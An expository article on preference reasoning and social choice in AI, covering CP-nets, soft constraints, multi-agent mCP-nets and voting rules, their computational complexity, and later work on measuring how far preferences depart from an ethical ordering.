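# Rossi, Venable and Walsh on preferences and social choice, and the work on ethical AI that followed

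## The 2011 book and its two ways of representing preferences

Preference reasoning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can store a person's likes and dislikes and use them to pick an option. When several people have a say, it overlaps with social choice theory, the part of economics that studies voting and other ways of turning many rankings into one decision. *A Short Introduction to Preferences* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2011) brings the two fields together in about seventy pages. Francesca Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable were then at the University of Padova, and Toby Walsh worked at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and at the University of New South Wales. The book is for students and researchers who want the basic results of computational social choice, which adds questions from computer science to the study of voting, such as how long it takes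 to find the winner and how hard it is to cheat.

The book has five chapters. The longest, which follows a two-page introduction, is on modelling preferences and mostly covers two formalisms, CP-nets and soft constraints. The chapter on uncertainty deals with people who give an interval instead of an exact level of preference, or give no level at all. Bistarelli and Rossi note in *Semiring-based soft constraints* that people leave such gaps because stating every number is tedious or because they want privacy. One remedy is to alternate between searching for a good solution and asking for a few of the missing numbers.

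The fourth chapter of *A Short Introduction to Preferences* covers voting, including a good deal on manipulation, where voters misreport their rankings to get a better result. The last chapter covers stable marriage, the problem of pairing off two groups so that no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they got. It also discusses ties, incomplete lists and manipulation in this setting, then returns to compact ways of writing down rankings, which someone with thousands of possible partners would need.

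That need arises throughout the subject. Voting theory usually assumes a short list of candidates. Walsh (2007), in *Preferences*, the slides of a conference talk, joked that Italy was the exception, and contrasted the usual ballot with all the restaurants in Vancouver's yellow pages and all the songs in iTunes. A domain can also be large because its outcomes combine several features, which are aspects of the decision that can each take several values. The features of a lunch, for example, include its cuisine, price, distance and noise level. An outcome fixes a value for every feature. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n outcomes, so ten features give 1,024, twenty give more than a million, which is too many for anyone to rank one by one, and thirty give more than a billion.

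CP-nets and soft constraints both avoid this by replacing the long ranking with statements about a few features at a time. Soft constraints use numbers to express these preferences, and CP-nets do not.

### CP-nets

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, gave the standard account of conditional preference networks. A CP-net is a directed graph with one node per feature. An arrow from one feature (the "parent") to another means that the preferred value of the second may depend on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks the feature's values for every combination of its parents' values.

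Every line of a preference table holds "all else being equal". Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table compared with a square one of similar height, wood and price.

A CP-net can take up much less space than an explicit ranking. With twenty yes-or-no features, each with no more than two parents, a CP-net needs at most eighty lines, while an explicit ranking must list just over a million outcomes.

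Take a dinner with two features, the main course and the wine. The diner prefers fish to beef, whatever the wine. With fish the diner prefers white wine to red, and with beef red to white. So the graph has a single arrow, from main course to wine, and the tables have three lines between them. Three comparisons are enough to order all four dinners:

1. Fish with white beats fish with red, because the main course is fish in both and the wine table puts white first.
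2. Fish with red beats beef with red, because the wine is the same in both and the diner prefers fish.
3. Beef with red beats beef with white, by the other line of the wine table.

The full order is therefore fish-white, fish-red, beef-red, beef-white. Each step down this list is a worsening flip, which changes one feature to a value that the CP-net ranks lower in that context.

The middle step ranks fish with red wine above beef with red, because the preference for fish holds whatever the wine. Fish with red has the wrong wine and beef with red has the second-choice main course, but the diner never said which fault was worse. Boutilier and colleagues, discussing a similar dinner of soup and wine, found it "somewhat surprising" that a violated preference at a parent counts for more than one at its child. A diner who would rather have beef with red than fish with red has filled in the wrong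 CP-net, perhaps without noticing.

Most CP-nets leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the dinner also includes a dessert, and the diner prefers cake to fruit regardless of the rest. Fish, white wine and fruit then has a better main course than beef, red wine and cake, but a worse dessert. No chain of worsening flips leads from either dinner to the other, so the two are incomparable. This is different from a tie, since the diner may well have a firm view about the two dinners that the tables do not contain.

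Finding the best outcome is easy as long as the graph has no cycles. The procedure gives each feature without parents its preferred value, then follows the arrows, giving every other feature the best value in light of those already chosen. For the dinner, this means fish first, then white wine, then cake. The procedure takes one step per feature, so its running time is linear in the number of features, and it always ends at a single best outcome. It also works when some values are already fixed. If the kitchen has run out of fish, for example, the procedure starts from beef and picks red wine.

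Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical record that works this way. A physician states how the CT image, the X-ray and the notes should appear together, and whenever a viewer opens or hides one part, a new sweep rearranges the others.

Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is much harder. One outcome dominates another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second, so a program has to find such a chain or show that none exists. It can also search upwards from the worse outcome, but an improving flip may not lead towards the better one. In an example from *CP-nets* about evening dress, the wearer prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and wants a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they differ. Does a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt dominate a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt?

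Suppose the search starts from the second outfit and changes the trousers to black. This is an improvement, but the search can no longer reach its target, because changing the trousers back to white would always make the outfit worse. If the search changes the jacket first, the colours differ, so a white shirt becomes the better one, and changing the shirt completes the search in two steps.

A reader can see this at a glance with three features, but with forty, a program may have to backtrack from many dead ends. Even a successful search can take a long time, because some features must change back and forth to create the right context for others. Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007), in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, point out that even some CP-nets without cycles have chains of exponential length between two outcomes.

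How hard the problem is depends on the shape of the graph. When the features are yes-or-no and the graph is a tree, Boutilier and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of features. For graphs only slightly more complex, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. A shop can still quickly list its products in an order that does not contradict the customer's CP-net, because it only needs to know that one product *may* go above another.

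Cycles in the graph add to the difficulty, but some ordinary preferences can't be represented without them. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues describe a diner who mainly wants the food and wine to match. Given meat, the diner prefers red wine, and given red wine, prefers meat. Fish and white wine are related in the same way. Both matched dinners are optimal, and neither dominates the other. An acyclic CP-net can't represent these preferences because it always has exactly one optimal outcome.

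Other cyclic tables are inconsistent. If the diner prefers white wine with fish and red with beef, but prefers beef when the wine is white and fish when it is red, then fish-white beats fish-red, which beats beef-red, which beats beef-white, which beats fish-white. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that, for CP-nets in general, testing dominance and detecting such inconsistencies are both PSPACE-complete, and researchers generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are even harder than those in NP.

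### Soft constraints

An ordinary constraint allows some combinations of values and forbids the rest. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, or with different penalties. In the early 1990s researchers proposed several versions of this idea, each with its own theory and algorithms. Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997), in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization*, brought them into a single framework using an algebraic structure called the c-semiring.

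A c-semiring is a tuple ⟨A, +, ×, 0, 1⟩. A is the set of preference levels, with 0 the worst and 1 the best. The operation × combines levels, and + compares them. Level b is at least as good as level a exactly when a + b = b. These operations need not be ordinary addition and multiplication. Each soft constraint covers a few features and assigns a level from A to every combination of their values. The levels an outcome gets from all the constraints are combined with × to give its overall level. Since 1 is the best level and combining any level with 1 leaves it unchanged, adding a constraint can never make an outcome better.

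Choosing A and the two operations gives a particular kind of soft constraint. These are the three most common:

| Instance | Levels | × (combine) | + (keep the better) | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | false, true | and | or | false | true |
| Fuzzy | numbers from 0 to 1 | minimum | maximum | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | costs from 0 to infinity | sum | minimum | infinity | 0 |

The choice among these instances determines whether a strength on one constraint can make up for a weakness on another. Suppose a restaurant guide scores menus on two constraints, how well the wine suits the food and how well the price suits the budget. One menu has satisfaction levels (0.9, 0.3) and another (0.5, 0.5). The fuzzy rule ranks menus by their lowest level, so the second menu wins, 0.5 against 0.3. Now suppose the guide uses costs instead, (1, 7) for one menu and (5, 5) for the other. The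 weighted rule adds up each menu's costs and selects the smallest total, so the (1, 7) menu wins, 8 against 10. If the guide compared only each menu's higher cost, the (5, 5) menu would win, 5 against 7.

*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) proposes both formalisms for ethical requirements and recommends fuzzy constraints for safety-critical uses, where the weakest point is what matters. Fuzzy constraints have a drawback that Bistarelli and Rossi call the "drowning effect". Only the worst level counts, so (0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3) come out equal.

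The levels can also be sets ordered by inclusion, or scores on several criteria at once, instead of points on a single scale. Two outcomes can then be incomparable, as in a CP-net.

The framework is so general that not every standard algorithm carries over to it directly. In *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues look back on almost thirty years of the framework and report that the standard technique for discarding bad values early carries over directly only when combining a level with itself leaves it unchanged. This holds when levels are combined by taking the minimum, but not when they are added. Weighted constraints, which add levels, therefore needed their own theory, which led to toulbar2, a solver that has since helped researchers design new proteins.

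### Where each formalism is easy, and a bridge between them

Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003) compared the two representations in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, while working on product configuration. In that setting, a manufacturer has hard constraints, such as which parts fit together, and soft ones, such as how long supply takes, while the customer has conditional preferences about the product. No single formalism handled both the constraints and the preferences well.

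Preferences are easier to state in a CP-net than with soft constraints. "I prefer red wine to white if there is meat" can be entered directly in a table. Soft constraints require numbers, such as 0.7 for red and 0.4 for white, and few people could explain where those numbers come from.

CP-nets and soft constraints differ in which tasks are computationally hard. Finding the best outcome takes one sweep through the variables in an acyclic CP-net, but is NP-hard in general for soft constraint problems. Comparing two given outcomes is NP-hard even for acyclic CP-nets, while soft constraints only require computing and comparing the outcomes' values.

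Domshlak and colleagues translated CP-nets into soft constraints, which make outcomes easy to compare. Their translation is approximate because a fast, exact one would provide a fast test for dominance, which cannot exist unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. The approximation keeps every ranking in the CP-net and adds others.

Their first version uses weighted constraints and gives each feature a weight, starting from the bottom of the graph. A feature with no children has weight 1. Any other feature's weight is the sum, over its children, of each child's weight times the number of values that child can have. In a given context, the best value of a feature has a penalty of zero, the second best has a penalty equal to the feature's weight, the third best twice the weight, and so on. A fault at a parent therefore has a larger penalty than all the faults it could prevent among its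 children combined, which is the priority already built into the CP-net.

In the two-feature dinner, the wine has weight 1 and the main course has weight 1 × 2 = 2. The penalties are 0 for fish-white, 1 for fish-red, 2 for beef-red and 3 for beef-white, which gives the order derived above. Comparing any two outcomes now takes time linear in the number of features.

When dessert is included again, at weight 1, the approximation ranks pairs of meals that the CP-net left incomparable. Fish, white wine and fruit has a penalty of 1, so it ranks above beef, red wine and cake, which has a penalty of 2. Fish, red wine and cake also has a penalty of 1, so it ties with fish, white wine and fruit, although the diner expressed no view on that pair either. These new rankings come from the shape of the graph. The main course outweighs dessert only because the choice of wine depends on it, and a diner who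 cares about dessert above all else would get the same weights. This may be harmless when recommending a dinner, but it is more serious when the purpose is to establish what somebody actually prefers.

The second version goes through the constraints in a fixed order and ranks two outcomes by the first constraint on which they differ. It never produces a tie, so it strictly ranks every incomparable pair. Domshlak and colleagues lean towards the weighted version as an approximation, calling it the "less brutal" of the two, because a tie at least leaves the choice to the user.

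### What social choice adds

When there are several diners instead of one, the weakest reasonable requirement for their joint decision is Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If everyone at the table prefers fish-white to beef-white, ordering beef-white is a mistake. The requirement rules out little beyond mistakes of that kind. For example, when two people have exactly opposite rankings, every outcome is Pareto optimal.

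Majority voting can produce circular preferences even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Walsh uses the example that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which also works with restaurants. Anne ranks Thai first, then Indian, then Italian. Bob ranks Indian first, then Italian, then Thai. Carol ranks Italian first, then Thai, then Indian. Two of the three prefer Thai to Indian, two prefer Indian to Italian, and two prefer Italian to Thai. Whichever restaurant they choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

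Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that a better voting rule will not remove the difficulty. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of at least three candidates into a group ranking, and must meet two modest-seeming conditions. If everyone prefers one candidate to another, so should the group. The group's order of two candidates should also depend only on how the voters order those two, so changing where voters rank the Italian restaurant cannot change the group's order of Thai and Indian. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group strictly prefers one candidate to another whenever one fixed voter does.

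Every real voting rule therefore fails at least one of these requirements. Pairwise majority meets both conditions and has no dictator, but it does not always produce a ranking, as the example of Anne, Bob and Carol showed. Rules that award points for each place on the ballot do produce a ranking, but they break the second condition because the gap in points between two candidates depends on which others voters rank between them.

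The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Walsh mentions the best-known exception, single-peaked preferences, for which fair rules exist. Preferences are single-peaked when every voter has an ideal point on a common scale, such as price, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that every voter has a complete ranking of the outcomes, but diners who describe their tastes with CP-nets usually don't, since many pairs of outcomes are incomparable for each of them. Rossi, Venable and Walsh had addressed that case in 2004 with mCP-nets, a formalism for groups.

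## mCP-nets: combining the preferences of several people

An mCP-net keeps a separate CP-net for each of m people, called agents, and compares outcomes by having the agents vote. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004) introduced the idea in *mCP nets* with the example of a dinner party. Alice and Carol prefer fish to beef, and Bob prefers beef to fish. All three want white wine with fish and red with beef. Each guest can have their own cheese or dessert, but Bob prefers whichever his girlfriend Alice has.

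Bob's tables must therefore mention a feature that he doesn't rank. The paper allows this with partial CP-nets, in which an agent may leave some features unranked. A feature is shared if the agent and at least one other agent rank it, as with the main course and the wine. It is private if nobody else ranks or refers to it, like Bob's choice of cheese or dessert. Alice's choice is a visible feature for Bob, because his tables refer to it without ranking it. Every feature must be ranked by at least one agent.

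Unranked features also need a rule for flips. Suppose Alice and Bob both have cheese and Alice switches to dessert. Bob has no view on what Alice eats, but his cheese has dropped from his first choice to his second, so the switch is a worsening flip for him. Changing an unranked feature is worsening if it makes things worse in the table of every feature that depends on it. It is indifferent if it makes things neither better nor worse in any of those tables, and incomparable if, for example, it makes things better in one table and worse in another. An agent prefers one outcome to another if a chain of worsening or indifferent flips, at least one of them worsening, leads from the first to the second.

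A partial CP-net can have several optimal outcomes even when its graph has no cycles. Bob's has two, both with beef and red wine. He and Alice have cheese in one and dessert in the other.

### Five ways to count the votes

To compare two outcomes, a program checks each agent's net in turn. The agent prefers the first outcome, prefers the second, is indifferent, or finds them incomparable. Nobody has to hand over a whole net, which helps when the agents want privacy. Rossi and colleagues define five rules for combining the answers:

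| Rule | Outcome α beats outcome β when |
|---|---|
| Pareto | every agent prefers α or is indifferent |
| Majority | the agents who prefer α outnumber all those who prefer β or find the two incomparable |
| Max | the agents who prefer α outnumber those who prefer β, and also outnumber those who find the two incomparable |
| Lex | the agents have a fixed order of importance, and the first one who is not indifferent prefers α |
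| Rank | α has a lower total rank than β |

The last rule gives each agent's optimal outcomes rank 0. Any other outcome's rank is the length of the shortest chain of worsening flips to it from an optimal one. The rule then adds up each outcome's ranks across all the agents, and outcomes with equal totals are tied.

Majority and Max can differ only when some agents find the pair incomparable. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2022) gives an example with four guests. Two prefer meat with red wine to fish with white, one prefers the reverse, and one finds the two incomparable. Majority leaves the pair unranked because the two guests who prefer meat with red do not outnumber the other two combined. Meat with red wins under Max because its two supporters outnumber the one guest who prefers the reverse and the one who finds the pair incomparable,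 each counted separately.

Leaving cheese and dessert aside, the party of three has four possible dinners. Alice and Carol rank them fish-white, fish-red, beef-red, beef-white. Bob ranks them beef-red, beef-white, fish-white, fish-red. Under Pareto, fish-white beats fish-red, beef-red beats beef-white, and every other pair is incomparable, so the host has two optimal dinners, fish-white and beef-red. Majority and Max both select fish-white, which beats each beef dinner by two votes to one. Lex selects beef-red if Bob comes first and fish-white otherwise.

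Rank gives a stranger result. Applying the paper's definition to the dinner produces these numbers:

| Dinner | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fish, red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Beef, white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Beef, red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The winner is still fish-white, but beef-white beats beef-red even though all three guests prefer beef-red. This contradicts the paper's theorem that if one outcome beats another under Pareto, it also does so under Rank. The paper's conclusion that a Rank-optimal outcome is always Pareto optimal fails too. If Carol stays at home, all four dinners total 2, so all are Rank optimal, including fish-red, which both remaining guests like less than fish-white.

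The trouble comes from measuring rank by the "shortest chain" of worsening flips. Alice gets from fish-white to beef-white in one worsening flip, by changing the main course. Beef-red takes two flips, even though she prefers it to beef-white. Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that, with yes-or-no features and no cycles, an outcome's rank is the number of features on which it differs from the agent's favourite, so it doesn't reflect whether the wine goes with the food. They also note that this rank can disagree with an agent's own preferences, though they don't draw the consequence for the 2004 theorem.

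One way to fix this is to measure the longest chain instead, as Haret and colleagues did in later work that Lukasiewicz and Malizia describe. The totals are then 2 for fish-white, 4 for beef-red, 5 for fish-red and 7 for beef-white, which agrees with every unanimous preference. However, counting the differing features no longer gives the rank.

The 2004 paper's claim that optimal outcomes exist under all five rules also needs correcting. Rossi and colleagues argue that none of the rules can rank α above β and also β above α, "and thus there can be no cycles", but this excludes only cycles of two outcomes. Condorcet's example can be written as an mCP-net with a single feature, whose values are a, b and c, and three agents, whose orders are abc, bca and cab. Every outcome loses to another by two votes to one, so none is optimal under Majority or Max.

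Yes-or-no features don't prevent the problem. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, an earlier paper with the same main title, gave an example with four agents and two such features. In terms of dinners, fish-white, fish-red, beef-red and beef-white form a circle, and each guest puts a different dinner first and ranks the rest in order around the circle. Each dinner therefore loses by three votes to one to the dinner before it. The existence claim does hold for Pareto, Lex and Rank.

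### Fairness and vetoes

Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter ranks all the outcomes and that the group must too, so it does not apply directly to mCP-nets. Rossi and colleagues adapted its conditions into five. A rule should be free, meaning that it can produce any ordering, and the ordering it produces should be transitive. The order of two outcomes should depend only on how the agents vote on those two (independence). If an agent moves an outcome up in their own ordering, that should never lower it in the group's (monotonicity). Finally, no single agent should dictate the result.

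Only Pareto meets all five, but it leaves more pairs unranked than any other rule. Majority and Max can fail transitivity, as the cycles above show. Lex has a dictator if the first agent ranks every pair. Rank violates independence because adding other outcomes can lengthen a chain.

Two of the conditions are easier to meet than they sound. No CP-net with two yes-or-no features can rank fish-white first and beef-red second, because any chain between them passes through one of the other dinners. To allow every ordering, the paper merges the two features into one with four values. Doing that for all the features would bring back the long explicit ranking that CP-nets were meant to avoid. The paper's definition of a dictator also ignores incomparability. A guest who finds all dinners incomparable can stop the Pareto rule from ranking any dinner above another, but she doesn't count as a dictator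 because she forces none of her preferences on the others.

Rossi, Venable and Walsh returned to this kind of power with Maria Silvia Pini in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (2009), which defines a weak dictator as an agent whom the result never contradicts. If a weak dictator prefers a to b, the group may leave the pair incomparable but can't rank b above a. Under Pareto, every agent has this veto.

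Their main theorem extends Arrow's to agents who may leave pairs of outcomes incomparable. It assumes at least two agents and at least three outcomes. The group's ordering may be incomplete too, but either its top outcomes must all be tied with each other, or its bottom ones must. Under these conditions, any rule that respects unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator. The theorem doesn't cover the Pareto ordering of the dinner, which has two incomparable outcomes at the top and two more at the bottom. It also assumes agents can submit any incomplete ordering, while CP-nets over a fixed set of features can express only some of them. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some rule for mCP-nets could avoid weak dictators, but this makes little difference to Pareto itself.

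Asking only for a set of winners doesn't remove the veto. Pini and colleagues showed that if no agent can gain by misreporting and every outcome can win outright, some agent always has at least one favourite among the winners. One rule they discuss returns everybody's favourites. For the dinner, it returns fish-white and beef-red, so the host still has to choose between them.

They found two cases where Majority works without giving anyone a veto. The first extends a theorem of Amartya Sen and requires the agents to have fairly similar preferences. For any three outcomes, there must be one that no agent puts in some particular place, such as last, however the agents fill in their missing comparisons. In the second case, the agents rank so few pairs that the group's ordering never contains a chain of three outcomes.

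A pair may also be unranked only because nobody has asked about it yet. For such cases, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2007), in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, studied possible winners, which win under at least one way of filling in the missing rankings, and necessary winners, which win under all of them. A program can use the two sets to decide what to ask next.

### How much computation the rules need

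In 2004, Rossi, Venable and Walsh judged Rank the hardest rule to compute, because their method worked out the rank of every outcome. That estimate was an upper limit, and so were their other estimates, which were exponential. Lukasiewicz and Malizia later settled most of the complexity questions for four of the five rules, all except Lex. They assumed yes-or-no features, graphs without cycles, and agents who rank every feature, so their results don't cover Bob's interest in Alice's dessert.

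| Question | Pareto | Majority | Max | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does α beat β? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | P-complete |
| Is α optimal? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | P-complete |
| Does any optimal outcome exist? | always | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | always |

Rank is the easy one to compute. A program finds each agent's favourite outcome with one sweep through the net, then gives each feature the value that occurs most often among the favourites. Two of the three guests have fish and white wine in their favourite dinner, so fish-white wins. "P-complete" means the task takes polynomial time but probably won't speed up much on parallel hardware. Rank is fast because it counts differing features, the same shortcut that put beef-white above beef-red.

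Max is at the other end of the range of difficulty. To show that α wins under Majority, a program only has to exhibit enough supporters, each with a chain of flips. Under Max it also has to establish how many agents are opposed and how many find the pair incomparable, which it can't do just by exhibiting supporters. The subscripts in the table are levels in a hierarchy of difficulty that has NP at level one. Every known general method for solving a Σ₃ᵖ-complete problem amounts to three nested exhaustive searches, and the existence question for Max is already that hard with eight agents.

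Finding one Pareto-optimal outcome, however, is easy under these assumptions. Alice's favourite dinner is Pareto-optimal, because any change would make her worse off. But choosing it isn't really a group decision, because it ignores everyone else's preferences.

### Voting on one feature at a time

All these rules compare complete outcomes, which Lukasiewicz and Malizia call global voting. Jérôme Lang proposed sequential voting, a less demanding method in which the agents settle one feature before they vote on the next. At the party, fish wins by two votes to one. Given fish, all three vote for white wine, so the host arrives at fish with white wine after two short ballots.

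This works because the main course comes before the wine in everyone's net. CP-nets are O-legal if they share one ordering of the features in which no feature depends on a later one. Without such an ordering, some agents have to vote on a feature before they know their preference.

Suppose Bob dines with two new guests, Dina and Emil, who both choose their food to suit the wine. Dina always prefers red, and wants fish with red and beef with white. Emil always prefers white, and wants fish with white and beef with red. If they vote on the main course first, Dina and Emil both choose fish, hoping to get their favourite wine afterwards. Fish wins, and then Bob and Emil outvote Dina for white. But beef-red would have beaten fish-white, or either of the other two dinners, by two votes to one. If they vote on the wine first and Bob votes for the red in his favourite dinner, beef-red wins, so whoever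 sets the order of the votes can decide the dinner.

Researchers have often avoided such paradoxes by assuming O-legality, which Lukasiewicz and Malizia call quite restrictive. Global voting doesn't need this assumption, but the complexity results in the table then apply.

### One CP-net for the whole group

With an mCP-net, a program has to store every agent's net and consult them all for each question. A probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, instead merges the nets once, by attaching probabilities to the preferences in each line of a table. The line for the main course at the party could put fish first with probability two thirds and beef first with probability one third. These probabilities show how large the minority is, but because each line has separate probabilities, the merged net no longer shows which preferences belong to the same person.

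Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, merge the nets into one ordinary CP-net instead. They look for the net that disagrees least with the agents' nets, counting only pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature. The best net can be exponentially larger than the agents' nets, so no polynomial-time method can always produce it. As a shortcut, they take each feature separately and keep the agent's table that has the fewest disagreements with the rest.

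A choice of dessert shows what the shortcut loses. One guest always prefers cake to fruit. Another wants cake with fish and fruit with beef, and a third wants cake with white wine and fruit with red. Following the majority for each of the four combinations of food and wine means serving cake except with beef and red wine. This gives three disagreements in total, while using any one guest's table gives four. The majority's table depends on both the food and the wine, although each guest's depends on at most one, which is why the best table becomes so large when there are many guests.

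Ali and colleagues proved that when each feature depends on at most one other, the shortcut never produces more than 4/3 of the minimum number of disagreements, so four against three is the worst case. The bound covers all tree-shaped CP-nets, which they consider expressive enough for many practical uses. For CP-nets in general, the shortcut is only guaranteed to produce at most twice the minimum.

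The guarantee covers only the number of disagreements, not whether a majority would accept the merged net's top-ranked outcome. The merged net's tables can also come from different people. If the wine table comes from someone who matches wine to food and the food table comes from someone who matches food to wine, the merged net has a cycle, even though neither person's own net had one.

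## CP-nets for ethics: measuring how far preferences depart from an ethical ordering

The voting rules for mCP-nets take the agents' preferences as given. If all the guests want the same harmful thing, all five rules select it. Francesca Rossi took up this problem, without Toby Walsh, in a project funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists her partners as Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement; the philosopher John Tasioulas of King's College London; Kristen Brent Venable; and Brian Williams of MIT, who works on scheduling under uncertainty.

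### From preferences to ethical orderings

Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) set out their plan in a short paper, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. They proposed replacing preference aggregation with "value/ethics/preference fusion", which would keep each agent's preferences consistent with its moral values and stop them from overriding ethical principles. Basic ethical laws would be hard constraints, and lower-ranked constraints would have priorities that depend on the context. There would also be a procedure for settling conflicts and a cap on the probability of breaking a law when the consequences are uncertain. The paper describes what the fusion should achieve but doesn't define it.

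It also asks whether the ethical principles could simply be the preferences of one more "dummy agent". The rules for mCP-nets suggest that this depends on how the agents vote. Under Majority, the others could outvote the ethical agent. Under Pareto, every agent would have a veto, including the ethical one. Lex comes closest to the plan if the ethical agent goes first, because the others then decide only where that agent is indifferent. But if the ethical agent finds two outcomes incomparable, Lex leaves them unranked whatever the other agents prefer. The ethical CP-net would therefore have to record indifference about everything it doesn't regulate.

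Greene and colleagues acknowledged that a rule such as "don't lie" is no use to a machine that can't tell which statements would be lies, and that theories based on consequences or virtues require just as much understanding of the situation. Rules also sometimes give unacceptable results, or none at all, which is why Aristotle thought a judge needed a sense of equity as well as the law. CP-nets don't help with these problems. Before a table can rank the values of a feature such as "is a lie", somebody has to choose that feature and something has to detect it.

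CP-nets might store the ethical ordering once somebody has one. In her 2016 talk *Moral Preferences*, Rossi described an ethical theory as a function from a context to a partial order over actions, and added that this was "not that different from what preferences define!" For example, a butler robot should make dinner, but it shouldn't cook the cat if the fridge is empty. She suggested merging two CP-nets, one for morality and one for preferences, with the preferences deciding only where they are consistent with the moral order.

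Other formalisms may suit other ethical theories better. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia and colleagues pair hard constraints with theories of duty. An action is permissible if it satisfies all the constraints, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. Weighted constraints suit utilitarianism, because minimising total cost amounts to maximising total utility. CP-nets suit theories that rank actions without numbers, though they can't represent every ordering. Comparing two outcomes in a CP-net may also take too long in an emergency, when a machine must choose between two terrible options. Soft constraints can represent any partial order, but in them two ethical merits can never combine into something better than either, and it is debatable whether ethics works like that.

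The work also drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judgements about preferences themselves. He proposed metarankings, which are rankings of preference orderings. For example, someone who prefers beef to fish may still think it would be better to prefer fish. Loreggia and colleagues suggested choosing a reference "moral CP-net" and ranking all other CP-nets by their distance from it. This required a way to measure the distance between two CP-nets.

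### A procedure with two thresholds

Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Rossi and Venable turned this into a procedure in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018). It uses one CP-net for a person's preferences and another for the ethical ordering. Rossi and Mattei explain in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) that the procedure follows the person's preferences if the distance between the two CP-nets is below a first threshold. Otherwise, it moves down the person's ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise, which a second threshold defines by the distance between decisions.

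In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues describe a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and run over certain small animals. Suppose there are three independent yes-or-no features: keeping to the speed limit, braking for animals, and dipping the headlights for oncoming cars. The ethical ordering prefers "yes" for each, and the driver prefers "no" for the first two. Suppose also that the CP-nets fail the first test, and that the second threshold accepts any decision that differs from the ethically best one on at most one feature.

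The driver's favourite outcome differs from the ethical optimum on two features, so the program has to move one step down the driver's preference ordering. The two acceptable compromises there are to keep to the limit and hit the animal, or to speed and brake for it. These are incomparable in the driver's CP-net and equally far from the ethical optimum, so the thresholds give no reason to choose one over the other. A program that checks the features in a fixed order will take whichever compromise it finds first.

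In their experiment, Loreggia and colleagues found that following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as measured by the person's own preferences. The size of any reduction depends on the thresholds, however. Strict thresholds can force a person to accept an option far down their preference ordering, whereas very loose ones allow every favourite and so cause no reduction.

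### Counting disagreements

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, started from the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of outcomes that two complete rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets usually leave some pairs incomparable, so the paper adds a penalty p. Each pair of outcomes contributes:

- 0 if both CP-nets rank it the same way, or if it is incomparable in both
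- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways
- p if one ranks it and it is incomparable in the other

To get a number between 0 and 1, the paper divides the total by the number of pairs that at least one of the CP-nets ranks. The penalty must be at least 0.5, because otherwise the direct distance between two CP-nets could be greater than the distance through a third. It must also be less than 1, so that leaving a pair unranked counts for less than reversing it. The experiments use 0.5.

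Alice and Bob from the dinner party differ in only one line of their tables, the one for the main course. Yet they disagree on four of the six pairs of dinners, every pair that compares fish with beef, so their distance is 2/3.

Awkwardly, the penalty can count a harmless preference as a departure from the ethical ordering. Suppose the ethical ordering ranks fish above beef and has no table for wine. A diner also prefers fish, and always likes white wine better than red. This diner agrees with the ethical ordering on everything it covers. But the diner ranks five pairs of dinners, and three of them are incomparable in the ethical ordering. The distance is therefore 3 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.3, almost a third of the way to the opposite of the ethical ordering.

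### Two fast approximations

Computing the exact distance requires comparing the full orderings of outcomes, and Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that no fast method exists. They offer two approximations that work directly on the CP-nets' tables. Both give each feature the same parents in the two CP-nets, repeating lines where necessary, and then add up a weight for every line on which the tables differ.

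O-CPD compares O-legal CP-nets, which share an ordering of the features. It corresponds to extending each partial order to a complete ranking, always giving priority to the earlier feature, and then counting the pairs that the two rankings order differently. With m yes-or-no features, each line that differs in a feature's preference table has weight 2^(m − 1 + a − q), where a is the number of features that come after that feature and q is the number of its parents. O-CPD divides the total weight by its largest possible value, 2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1).

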